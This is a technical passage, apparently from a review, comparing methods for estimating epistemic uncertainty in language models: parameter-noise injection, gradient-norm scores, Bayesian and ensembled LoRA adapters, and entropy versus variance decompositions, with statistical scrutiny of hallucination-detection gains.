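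The choice of α is a bigger problem for the Bayesian interpretation. Liu and colleagues try six values from 0.01 to 0.11 and keep the one that works best on validation questions. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the best value was 0.03 on GSM8K, 0.07 on the commonsense questions in CSQA and 0.01 on the trivia questions in TriviaQA. A posterior depends on the model and its training data, so its width can't change with the type of question. In practice, experimenters adjust α, like the temperature, to make errors easier to detect.

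Liu and colleagues also tested a variant that leaves less freedom in choosing the noise. It sets the noise's upper limit to 0.3 times the typical size of the activations for all three question sets. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this kept more than half of the improvement on each set. But they still chose the ratio using labelled validation questions, rather than by estimating how far the parameters could move while still fitting the training data.

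Noise injection is best understood as a test of how stable an answer is when random noise of a chosen size is added to the model's parameters. Stability may well be a good sign that an answer is right, but calling the result epistemic uncertainty requires assuming that the noise resembles the variation in parameters that the training data doesn't rule out.

### Replacing random draws with a gradient

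For small changes to the parameters, calculus can predict the effect on an answer without any random draws. Grünefeld and colleagues use this to estimate epistemic uncertainty from the gradient. They start from variance, not entropy. Let *p*(θ) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to a particular answer. The variance of the yes-or-no event that the answer is this one splits into two terms:

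$$\mathrm{Var}[y] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p(\theta)(1-p(\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[p(\theta)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

For the earlier yes-or-no question with two plausible settings, this split agrees with the one based on entropy. Grünefeld and colleagues prefer variance because mutual information lacks some properties expected of an uncertainty measure, such as being largest under complete ignorance.

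To estimate the epistemic term, they approximate *p* by a straight line around the trained parameters θ*, a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$p(\theta) \approx p(\theta^*) + g^\top(\theta - \theta^*), \qquad g = \nabla_\theta\, p(\theta)\big|_{\theta^*}$$

The first term is a constant and has no variance. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the parameters under the posterior, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p(\theta)] \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g$$

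This still contains the enormous matrix Σ. Grünefeld and colleagues assume that the parameters vary independently and all have the same variance σ². Then Σ = σ²*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, and the estimate becomes

$$g^\top (\sigma^2 I)\, g = \sigma^2 \sum_i g_i^2 = \sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

Dropping σ², the unknown scale factor mentioned earlier, leaves the squared length of the gradient as the score.

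The simplification can go wrong when the training data determine some parameters more precisely than others. Suppose a model has two parameters, with gradients of 0.3 and −0.1. The simplified score is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and 90% of it comes from the first parameter. But if the first parameter has a variance of 0.01 and the second has a variance of 1, the correct value is 0.0009 + 0.01 = 0.0109, and more than 90% of it comes from the second parameter.

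For answers longer than a token, the probability of the whole text falls exponentially with length. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore use the average of the token probabilities and take the gradient of that. For two tokens with gradients *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub>, the score is

$$\Big\lVert \tfrac{1}{2}(g_1 + g_2) \Big\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + \lVert g_2\rVert^2 + 2\, g_1^\top g_2\big)$$

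The last term is negative if a change that makes one token more likely makes the other less likely, because such a change has little effect on the average. One backward pass, the calculation used in training to get gradients, gives the score for the entire answer. The token probabilities from the same calculation also give an aleatoric estimate, the average of *p*(1 − *p*).

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the trained parameters. In logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier, the gradient is *p*(1 − *p*) times the input vector *x*, so the score is *p*²(1 − *p*)²‖*x*‖². It falls from 0.0625‖*x*‖² when *p* = 0.5 to about 0.0001‖*x*‖² when *p* = 0.99. Language models are more complicated, but their softmax also flattens as a probability approaches 1. The score can therefore be low for a model nearly certain of a wrong answer, even if a distant parameter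 setting would fit the training data equally well and give a different answer. Overconfidence of this kind was the main reason for perturbing parameters.

### The case for equal variances

Grünefeld and colleagues first argue that the obvious alternative may be worse. That alternative estimates each parameter's variance from how sharply the loss curves as the parameter changes, which requires training data. Without the original data, one has to use other text, and the estimate then depends on which text is used.

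They demonstrated the problem with a classifier of 1,185 parameters that separates points in concentric rings. The correct uncertainty is symmetric between the top and bottom halves of the plane. When they estimated variances using only points from the top half, the ratio of average uncertainty in the top half to that in the bottom half was 0.05. When they used points from the bottom half instead, the ratio was 19. With equal variances, it was 1.06.

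A similar test used DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort newsgroup posts into 20 categories. Grünefeld and colleagues used variances from posts on all subjects as the reference and considered only the final layer's 15,380 parameters. Equal variances ranked test posts almost as the reference did, with a rank correlation of 0.979. The correlation was lower, between 0.920 and 0.962, for variances from posts on a single group of topics, and slightly higher, at 0.984, for variances from a representative sample.

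The reference may favour equal variances here because it combines a curvature estimate from a small sample of posts with a prior that gives every parameter the same variance. The prior dominates wherever the posts provide little information.

The other main argument is about large networks, where the loss curves sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. Methods that invert the curvature matrix *F* first add a constant λ to each direction for stability, so a direction with curvature *f* gets a variance of 1/(*f* + λ). With λ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.001 gets a variance of 0.999, and almost all the other flat directions get about the same, so only the few sharp directions differ. Grünefeld and colleagues cite work on language models in which λ dominates so much that the inverted matrix is practically a multiple of the identity. They also cite related tasks, such as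 tracing a prediction back to training examples, in which replacing the matrix with the identity does little harm.

The few sharp directions are the ones the training data determined. They probably matter more than their number suggests, because a model's answers depend on what it has learned. Using equal variances treats these directions as no better known than the others, which discards the information that separates a well-learned fact from a poorly learned one. Any difference between the two kinds of fact must then appear in the gradient itself. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that it does, because training tends to shrink the gradients of the loss on familiar examples, but they offer this as support rather than proof.

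### Checks on problems small enough to solve

Markov chain Monte Carlo can properly sample the posterior of a tiny model. It moves through parameter space step by step, visiting settings roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Each step requires measuring how well a setting fits the training data, which takes little compute when the model has a few thousand parameters.

Grünefeld and colleagues used this method to compute the epistemic variance directly and compared it with their estimate. On some of the problems, they also tested a Laplace approximation, which uses the measured curvature instead of equal variances. The table gives the rank correlations with the Monte Carlo values.

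| Problem | Gradient norm | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, XOR pattern | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Several classes, clusters | 0.97 | – |
| Several classes, spirals | 0.91 | – |
| Several classes, rings | 0.97 | – |
| Predicting a number, linear | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Predicting a number, nonlinear | 0.81 | 0.97 |

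Equal variances clearly reduced accuracy on the nonlinear regression problem, where the curvature in the sharpest direction was about 15,000 times that in the flattest. On two-class rings, using the measured curvature barely helped, so equal variances were not the main cause of the poor result there. The more likely cause is something both methods share, such as the straight-line approximation.

Grünefeld and colleagues tested the effect of size by training models with 12 to about a million parameters on a rings problem. The rank correlation was 0.97 for the smallest model, fell to a low of 0.66 at around 17,000 parameters, and recovered to 0.87 for the largest. They take the recovery as a sign that the estimate will keep improving with scale.

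Monte Carlo becomes too slow beyond that size, so they used a faster reference to extend the study to 67 million parameters. The rank correlation was at least 0.96 at every size, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the faster reference and the gradient estimate both assume that the parameters are independent. The ordinary correlation peaked at 0.79, for about 270,000 parameters, and was 0.70 for the largest model.

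Language models have ten to a hundred or more times as many parameters as that, and very different training data. The checks show that the squared gradient norm can track posterior variance in classification, sometimes closely, but they don't establish that it does so in a language model. Whether posterior variance identifies wrong answers is a separate question.

### Learning a distribution over adapters

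If the full set of parameters is too large for Bayesian methods, one option is to apply them to a small part. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a pretrained weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> frozen during fine-tuning and learns a correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

*B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one. They share a small dimension *r*, called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the original. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reviews the Bayesian versions of this technique, which average predictions over a distribution of adapters.

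The distribution covers only the uncertainty about the adapter that remains after fine-tuning, because *W*<sub>0</sub> is fixed. If a model learned a false fact in pretraining and the fine-tuning data don't bear on it, every plausible adapter may leave the error in place. However, the fine-tuning data are available, so these methods can use them to decide how far to vary the parameters.

A Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained adapter and puts a Gaussian distribution around it. The covariance is (*F* + λ*I*)<sup>−1</sup>, where *F* measures curvature on the fine-tuning data, so a parameter can vary widely only where that has little effect on the fit. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) makes this manageable by approximating *F* in each layer as a product of two smaller matrices, one of which is tiny. For Llama-2-7B the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as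 big as the original weight matrix, so the method also compresses it to a low rank. Prediction uses the same linear approximation as the gradient norm estimate, but applies it to the logits and keeps the curvature *F*.

Variational methods learn the distribution during fine-tuning. In *BLoB* (2024), each entry of *A* has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. At each training step, the program draws one version of the adapter:

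$$W = W_0 + B(A_\mu + A_\sigma \cdot \epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

It then adjusts *B*, *A*<sub>μ</sub> and *A*<sub>σ</sub> to increase

$$\log p(D \mid W) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(A)\,\|\,p(A)\big)$$

where β is a weight. The first term rewards fit, and by itself it would usually push the noise towards zero. The second penalises distance from a broad prior, which keeps the noise from vanishing. Entries that matter to the fit end up with small standard deviations and the rest with larger ones.

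Samplawski and colleagues also describe ScalaBL, which places all the randomness in a vector of *r* numbers between *B* and *A*. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both matrices random but controls them through small auxiliary matrices. The method adds about 420,000 parameters, and training takes about 1.2 times as much compute as ordinary LoRA.

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a method closer to noise injection, adding Gaussian noise of a single overall size to a finished adapter, again through *A*. As Samplawski and colleagues explain, the size is set by searching for the greatest uncertainty that keeps performance on a reference set within a fixed tolerance. This rule fits the idea of plausible parameters better than Liu and colleagues' choice of α, because it limits the noise by how well the perturbed model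 performs rather than by how well the noise exposes mistakes.

### Training several adapters

The simplest way to get different models that fit the same data is to train more than one. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) point out in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* that even five copies of a large model may take up too much memory to hold at once. But adapters are so small that many can share one frozen model.

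Usually, the adapters differ only in their random seeds. Manchingal and colleagues also vary the rank (4, 8 or 16), the learning rate and the set of weight matrices that each of their five adapters corrects. They train each adapter on its own bootstrap sample, drawn from the training set with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. They aim to cover fine-tuning choices that the data do not determine. For comparison, they draw 20 parameter settings from a Laplace approximation around one adapter.

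*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) treats the members of such an ensemble as an approximation to the posterior. The approximation is loose because training optimizes for a good solution rather than sampling solutions in proportion to their probability, and because five or ten members are a very small sample. But separate training runs can reach solutions that are far apart, while adding Gaussian noise to one adapter produces only nearby solutions. An ensemble is therefore more likely to reveal when a confident answer depended on the particular training run.

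Dropout, which switches off random units during training, may provide an ensemble with less compute. If it is left on after training, each run gives a different prediction. The Bayesian interpretation assumes that the model was trained with dropout, but many language models, including the Llama family, were not. When Liu and colleagues switched off 1% of the outputs from upper MLP layers, accuracy on CSQA fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. With their additive noise, it was 70.8%. Samplawski and colleagues avoid the mismatch by using dropout in the adapter both during and after fine-tuning.

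### What each method requires

| Method | Needed besides the weights | Preparation | Work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Labelled questions | Search for α | About 10 responses, in parallel |
| Gradient norm | Nothing | None | One backward pass per answer |
| Laplace approximation | Fine-tuning data | One fine-tuning run and a curvature estimate | One pass with derivatives, and a lot of memory |
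| Training-free adapter noise | Fine-tuning data and a reference set | One fine-tuning run and a search for the noise size | About 10 passes |
| Variational adapter | Fine-tuning data | One fine-tuning run, somewhat longer | About 10 passes |
| LoRA ensemble | Fine-tuning data | 5 to 10 fine-tuning runs | 5 to 10 passes |

The gradient norm is the fastest to compute. Grünefeld and colleagues measured 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 4.5 to 11.3 seconds for entropy scores based on ten extra samples. Noise injection takes about as long as the repeated sampling it modifies.

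The adapter methods need one pass for each token of the answer, so a single-token answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, needs only one. Samplawski and colleagues measured time and memory on models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Running the draws one after another kept memory use at the level of a single adapter but made prediction much slower. The Laplace approximation avoided repeated passes but was still slower than a single adapter, and its memory use grew steeply with model size.

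All of these methods require access to the model's weights, or at least control over its activations while it runs. Someone who can only send questions to a model and read its replies can still measure disagreement among samples, but cannot perturb the parameters.

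## Do the two measures respond to different features of the output?

Access to a model's weights is worthwhile only if perturbing them reveals something that repeated sampling can't. In theory it does, because sampling uses one model's predictions, while perturbation also reflects how much other plausible models would disagree with that model.

Suppose *S* parameter settings give the predictions *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>S</sub>*, with average *p̄*. For such a finite collection of models, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, write the entropy decomposition as

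$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathrm{KL}(p_s \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information, written here as the average divergence of each model's prediction from the prediction of the whole group.

The variance decomposition, which the gradient norm estimate relies on, deals with a single answer. If *p* is now the probability of that answer and *p̄* is its average, the decomposition splits *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) into an aleatoric part, the average of *p*(1 − *p*), and an epistemic part, the variance of *p*.

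In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) derive both splits from the expected penalty of a forecaster who states a probability and is penalized according to what happens. Total uncertainty is the lowest expected penalty for a forecaster who knows only which predictions are plausible. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected penalty for one who also learns which prediction is correct. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, or how much learning the correct prediction lowers the expected penalty. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, total and aleatoric uncertainty are entropies and epistemic uncertainty is a mutual information. If the penalty is the squared error, all three are variances.

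### Three ways to be evenly split

The table applies both decompositions to the earlier yes-or-no question with two equally plausible models, and adds a case in between.

| Probability of "yes" in the two models | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information | Average *p*(1 − *p*) | Variance of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
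| 1 and 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.25 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 in every row, so anyone who draws answers from it gets an even mix of "yes" and "no" and can't tell the three cases apart.

Sampling from only one of the models doesn't help either, at any temperature, because its samples don't depend on whether the other model agrees with it.

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines the epistemic uncertainty of a single probabilistic predictor as zero, because the predictor's output includes no uncertainty about the distribution itself. The model may still lack knowledge, since a calibrated model's samples can also disagree because it doesn't know the answer.

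The two decompositions also differ in what they count as aleatoric when there are more than two possible answers. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) compares three next-token distributions over a vocabulary of 50,000. In the first, one token has a probability of 0.95 and the rest share 0.05. In the second, the top token has 0.15 and a thousand others share 0.85. In the third, two tokens have 0.5 each.

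For the top token, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.05, 0.13 and 0.25 in the three cases, so the tie is the most uncertain by this measure. The entropies are 0.74, 6.29 and 0.69 nats, so by entropy the tie is the least uncertain, slightly below the distribution whose top token has 95% probability. The measures disagree because entropy includes the many improbable tokens, while the variance of one answer depends only on that answer's probability.

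### What the entropy of noisy samples measures

Liu and colleagues draw new noise for each response and sample at a temperature above zero, so the frequencies of the answers estimate the averaged prediction *p̄*. The entropy of these frequencies therefore measures total uncertainty, not epistemic uncertainty alone. If the three rows of the table described perturbed models, they would all get the same score, apart from sampling error.

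Isolating the mutual information would require generating several responses with each noise vector, calculating an entropy for each vector, and subtracting the average from the total entropy. Ten vectors with ten responses each would need 100 responses instead of 10. The result would also tend to be too high, because entropy estimated from a small sample is usually too low, and each vector's sample is a tenth the size of the pooled one. For two equally likely answers, this bias would add roughly 0.05 nats.

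If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the model's probabilities can replace the repeated responses, which makes the calculation easy for any set of perturbed models. This shortcut doesn't work for longer answers. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues say that mutual information has no tractable estimator for models as large as language models, and they use the gradient norm instead.

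At temperature zero, each perturbed model gives only one answer, so the average entropy is zero and all of the observed entropy is mutual information between the noise and the greedy answer. But greedy decoding exaggerates small differences. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.51 under one noise vector and 0.49 under another. Greedy decoding produces opposite answers, with a mutual information of 0.69 nats. The mutual information between the noise and an answer sampled at *T* = 1 is only 0.0002 nats, because the two models make almost the same prediction. A change of answer under noise can therefore come from a near-tie between answers as well as from a serious disagreement between the perturbed models.

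### Margin and sensitivity

A simple model separates these two causes. It is an original illustration rather than a published result. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and let the margin *m* be the logit of the favoured answer minus the logit of the weaker one. Sampling at temperature *T* gives the weaker answer with probability

$$P_{\text{sample}} = \sigma(-m/T), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

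Now use greedy decoding, but add independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation τ to every parameter. For small noise, the margin changes by about the sum of each parameter's noise times the derivative of *m* with respect to that parameter. This sum is also Gaussian, with standard deviation

$$s = \tau\,\lVert \nabla_\theta m \rVert$$

The model gives the weaker answer when the noise pushes the margin below zero, which happens with probability

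$$P_{\text{noise}} = \Phi(-m/s)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

With a margin of *m* = 2, sampling at *T* = 1 gives the weaker answer 12% of the time. Parameter noise gives it 16% of the time if *s* = 2, but only about 0.003% of the time if *s* = 0.5. Both probabilities depend on the margin, but only the one under noise depends on how sensitive the margin is to the parameters.

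If *s* were the same for every question, the two methods would rank questions identically, since both probabilities fall as *m* grows. Perturbation adds information only because some margins are more sensitive to noise than others, which can reverse the ranking. For example, if one question has a margin of 4 and *s* = 4, and another has a margin of 1 and *s* = 0.5, sampling at *T* = 1 gives the weaker answer 2% of the time on the first question and 27% on the second. Noise gives it 16% of the time on the first and 2% on the second. The correlation of 0.58 that Liu and colleagues found between the two scores is consistent with a mixture of shared and separate causes.

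Combining noise with a positive temperature, as they do by default, gives the weaker answer with a probability of about

$$P_{\text{both}} \approx \sigma\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sqrt{T^2 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

Under a standard approximation for averaging a logistic function over Gaussian noise, the noise has much the same effect as raising the temperature, by an amount that depends on the question. At *T* = 0.5, the effective temperature is about 0.59 for a question with *s* = 0.5 and 1.35 for one with *s* = 2. If both questions have a margin of 2, the less likely answer comes up about 3% of the time on the first and 18% on the second, compared with 2% on either without noise. Noise can therefore reorder two-answer questions even when the probabilities are exact, unlike an ordinary change of temperature.

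An improvement from added noise also therefore has two possible explanations. The noise may have revealed which questions have sensitive margins, or the original temperature may have been too low for ten samples to show much disagreement. In the second case, a higher temperature might have helped as much.

The illustration leaves out some complications. Large noise can change a margin in ways its gradient doesn't predict, and a third answer may overtake both of the others. Noise that isn't centred on zero, such as the default used by Liu and colleagues, also pushes each margin in a particular direction. In their test on commonsense questions, however, zero-centred noise gave about three quarters of the improvement.

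### Why a confident answer gets a small gradient

The gradient norm estimate depends on the same two quantities, and the earlier formula for logistic regression is a special case. For any number of possible answers, let *m* be the log odds of the model's answer against all the alternatives together, so that *p* = σ(*m*). The derivative of σ(*m*) is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta p = p(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta m, \qquad \lVert\nabla_\theta p\rVert^2 = p^2(1-p)^2\,\lVert\nabla_\theta m\rVert^2$$

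The first factor is the square of *p*(1 − *p*), the aleatoric estimate from the same calculation. Only the second factor measures sensitivity. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty therefore depends heavily on how evenly balanced the model's prediction is, which sampling also measures.

The first factor is about 63,000 times smaller at *p* = 0.999 than at *p* = 0.5. A confidently wrong answer would score as high as a balanced one only if the gradient of its log odds were 250 times as long.

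Greedy decoding under noise doesn't have this particular weakness. An answer with *p* = 0.999 has a margin *m* of 6.9. If the noise moves the margin with a standard deviation of 6.9, a two-answer model switches answers 16% of the time. The true variance of *p* under this noise is about 0.10, but the gradient estimate, τ²‖∇*p*‖², is only about 0.00005. The curve σ(*m*) is almost flat near *p* = 0.999, so a straight-line approximation there misses the steep drop at smaller margins. But the noise has to be large enough to reach that drop, and noise of that size will also disturb many correct answers.

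Grünefeld and colleagues validated their method on three small two-class problems, where the rank correlation between the gradient norm and the Laplace approximation was between 0.98 and 1.00. The shared factor, *p*²(1 − *p*)², also helps explain this agreement, because it can vary so much between inputs that it largely determines their order under both estimates. Grünefeld and colleagues likewise point to the sigmoid function compressing outputs. Close agreement between two such estimates is therefore weak evidence that either captures the model's sensitivity.

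The aleatoric and epistemic estimates can move in opposite directions in language models. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues tested five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. At each step of a model's written reasoning, they measured the model's uncertainty about its final answer. Wrong answers tended to have higher entropy and higher *p*(1 − *p*) than right ones, but a lower gradient norm.

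They suggest that the wrong answers were closer to the models' training data. For a single-token answer, the formula would imply, more specifically, that the log odds of wrong answers were less sensitive to the parameters than those of right ones. The answers they tested were often longer than one token, and they averaged the gradients over the tokens. Gradients that point in unrelated directions partly cancel when averaged, so a longer answer tends to get a lower score. If wrong answers came with longer final passages, length could explain part of the difference. Either way, the gradient norm responded to something that the entropy did not, though in the wrong direction for detecting errors.

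### Is mutual information a measure of ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues accept the algebra of the entropy decomposition but doubt that mutual information measures a lack of knowledge. Their main examples use a yes-or-no question with different sets of plausible values for *p*, the probability of "yes". The table gives the mutual information in nats, with the variance for comparison.

| Plausible values of *p* | Mutual information | Variance of *p* |
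|---|---|---|
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.19 | 0.083 |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, equally likely | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85, equally likely | 0.030 | 0.013 |

The decomposition attributes only 0.19 of the second row's 0.69 nats to epistemic uncertainty and the rest to aleatoric uncertainty. One would expect epistemic uncertainty to be highest in this row, which Wimmer and colleagues take to represent complete ignorance because every value of *p* is equally plausible. It is highest in the first row instead, where the learner already knows that the answer is certain but not which answer it is. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions rather than ignorance.

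The objection is fair, but it matters less for hallucination detection than in general. A factual question with one correct answer is much like the first row, because *p* would be 0 or 1 for anyone who knew the fact. Conflict between plausible models is then what an experimenter wants to find.

Their next objection concerns the last two rows. Both ranges are 0.4 wide, so the learner seems equally well informed in each case, yet the mutual information differs. They give 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the difference is real but smaller than they state. Examples closer to certainty show the effect more clearly. Two models with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020 nats, while two with probabilities of 0.8 and 1 have 0.075, although the gap is 0.2 in both pairs.

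They also claim that mutual information can fail to rise when the plausible predictions spread out around the same average. This seems wrong. The total entropy depends only on the average prediction, so it stays the same. Because entropy is concave, the average entropy of the individual predictions must fall, so the mutual information must rise. Their example compares two sets of predictions with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5, so it doesn't test the claim. Sale and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the earlier paper, prove that a version of the measure calculated separately for each answer does rise. For a yes-or-no question, that version is twice the mutual information.

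Sale and colleagues propose variance as a replacement. It meets the objection about location, as the last two rows of the table show, because moving a set of values doesn't change its variance, but it doesn't meet the objection about ignorance. The variance is also highest, at 0.25, when *p* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and is only a third of that when every value is equally plausible. Sale and colleagues acknowledge this in their theorem, where they claim the maximum under complete ignorance only for total uncertainty. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that the variance decomposition avoids the violations found in mutual information.

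Variance also has a drawback for finding confident errors. When plausible predictions differ only slightly, the two measures are related by

$$I \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p]}{2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

For small noise, the variance is about *p*²(1 − *p*)²*s*², so the mutual information is about *p*(1 − *p*)*s*²/2. With the same *s*, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.999 reduces the mutual information by a factor of 250 and the variance by a factor of 63,000. Mutual information is therefore less likely than the variance to miss a sensitive but confident answer, because of the dependence on location that Wimmer and colleagues criticise.

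In both decompositions, the aleatoric term is an average over the models that the learner currently considers plausible, so it only estimates the true randomness and can be wrong when the learner knows little. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing amounts of data and expected the aleatoric estimate to rise toward its true value. In three of four cases it started high and fell, although more data is not supposed to reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

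In practice, the choice between the two formulas may matter little. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five image classifiers and tested how well mutual information and variance identified pictures from a different dataset. Over four pairs of datasets, the AUROCs for the two measures differed by at most 0.013. The study did not test error detection or language models, but the result may carry over because both measures start from the same set of predictions and usually rank disagreements in a similar order.

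How the models are chosen can make a bigger difference. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise rectangles, then showed them irregular polygons and measured uncertainty with the same entropy formulas throughout. Both kinds of uncertainty increased in an ensemble of separately trained networks. In a Laplace approximation around one network, the increase was almost entirely epistemic, and total uncertainty was about five times as high.

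## Does adding parameter noise to temperature sampling find more wrong answers?

Parameter noise can change how questions rank by uncertainty, because some answers change more easily than others. To test whether the new ranking is better at identifying errors, Liu and colleagues drew ten responses to each question at a temperature of 0.5, with and without noise in the upper MLP layers, and used answer entropy to predict which questions the model had got wrong.

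The test used 1,319 questions from GSM8K, 1,221 from CSQA and 9,960 from TriviaQA. On GSM8K and CSQA, the prompt included worked examples, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. It answered the TriviaQA questions briefly and without a supporting passage. The table gives the AUROCs without and with noise.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
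| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.781 → 0.813 | 0.730 → 0.750 | 0.776 → 0.794 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

Noise raised the AUROC in all fifteen comparisons, though by only 0.0002 for Phi-3-mini on TriviaQA. The average gain was 0.044 on GSM8K, 0.018 on CSQA and 0.011 on TriviaQA. For a sixth model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, noise raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.765 to 0.827.

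For Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, adding noise raises the share of pairs that entropy orders correctly from 72 in 100 to about 76. This gain is worthwhile because adding the noise takes almost no extra computation. Gemma's gain on GSM8K is larger, but its entropy orders pairs barely better than chance without the noise and would still be of little practical use with it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that GSM8K and CSQA benefit more because the model writes out its reasoning, so uncertainty accumulates over many steps. This fits the difference between GSM8K and TriviaQA, but it fits CSQA less well, because the gains there are closer to those on TriviaQA even though the model also writes out its reasoning. For Phi-3-mini on TriviaQA, they think the score was already close to its limit. Its AUROC of 0.82 is well below the maximum of 1, but answer entropy may not be able to score much higher if many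 of the errors it misses are wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample.

### How certain are the gains?

For each setup, Liu and colleagues generated 40 responses per question, drew ten of them 25 times, and reported the mean AUROC with a 95% interval. On GSM8K the intervals are between ±0.003 and ±0.008, much smaller than most of the gains. But the intervals only cover variation in which responses come up, not the uncertainty from using one particular set of questions.

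The gains on GSM8K are uncertain because it has only 1,319 questions. With about a quarter of them answered correctly, a standard formula gives an AUROC near 0.72 a standard error of about 0.015. Part of this error cancels in the comparison because the same questions are used with and without noise. If the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.7 across different sets of questions, the 95% interval for the gain would be about ±0.023. The gain of 0.046 for Llama-2-7B-chat would then be clear, but the gain of 0.021 for Llama-2-13B-chat would not. CSQA is about the same size, so most of its gains are also too small to be convincing individually. TriviaQA has many more questions, so its estimates are more precise.

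Adding noise did better in all fifteen comparisons, which would rarely happen by chance, even given that the models were tested on the same questions. This consistency is better evidence than any single gain. It is fairly safe to conclude that the noisy runs detected errors better, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

Noise also complicates the grading, because it can change which questions count as wrong. The small rise in accuracy for Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K is a net change of about six questions, but more than that could have changed in each direction. Most would be questions where the vote was close. A cleaner test would grade a single answer to each question from the unmodified model and compare how well each score predicts the errors. That is also closer to what someone using the unmodified model would want to know.

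### Would a better temperature have done as well?

The comparison favors noise because Liu and colleagues tuned the noise limit α for each model and question set but kept the temperature at 0.5 throughout. In Cecere and colleagues' experiments, picking a temperature at random instead of using the best one lowered AUROC by about 0.04, about as much as adding noise raised it on GSM8K.

Less tuning reduces the gain. When the noise was scaled by a single ratio for all question sets, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 0.799 on GSM8K instead of 0.827, and its gain over temperature alone fell from 0.062 to 0.034.

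A temperature of 0.5 is not an obviously weak baseline. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) tested several temperatures with Mistral-7B-v0.1 and found that detection was generally best around 0.5 and 1.0 and got worse at extreme values. But the gains from noise on TriviaQA are so small that a modest gain from changing the temperature could match them. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TriviaQA and found that raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other samples, from 0.842 to 0.874. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose only from 0.816 to 0.821, and that of predictive entropy from 0.779 to 0.782. The gain from changing the temperature therefore depends on the uncertainty score, and nobody seems to have measured it for answer entropy on TriviaQA with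 and without noise.

For GSM8K there is a direct test. Liu and colleagues varied both settings for Llama-2-7B-chat, with these AUROCs:

| Temperature | No noise | α = 0.01 | α = 0.03 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.07 | α = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
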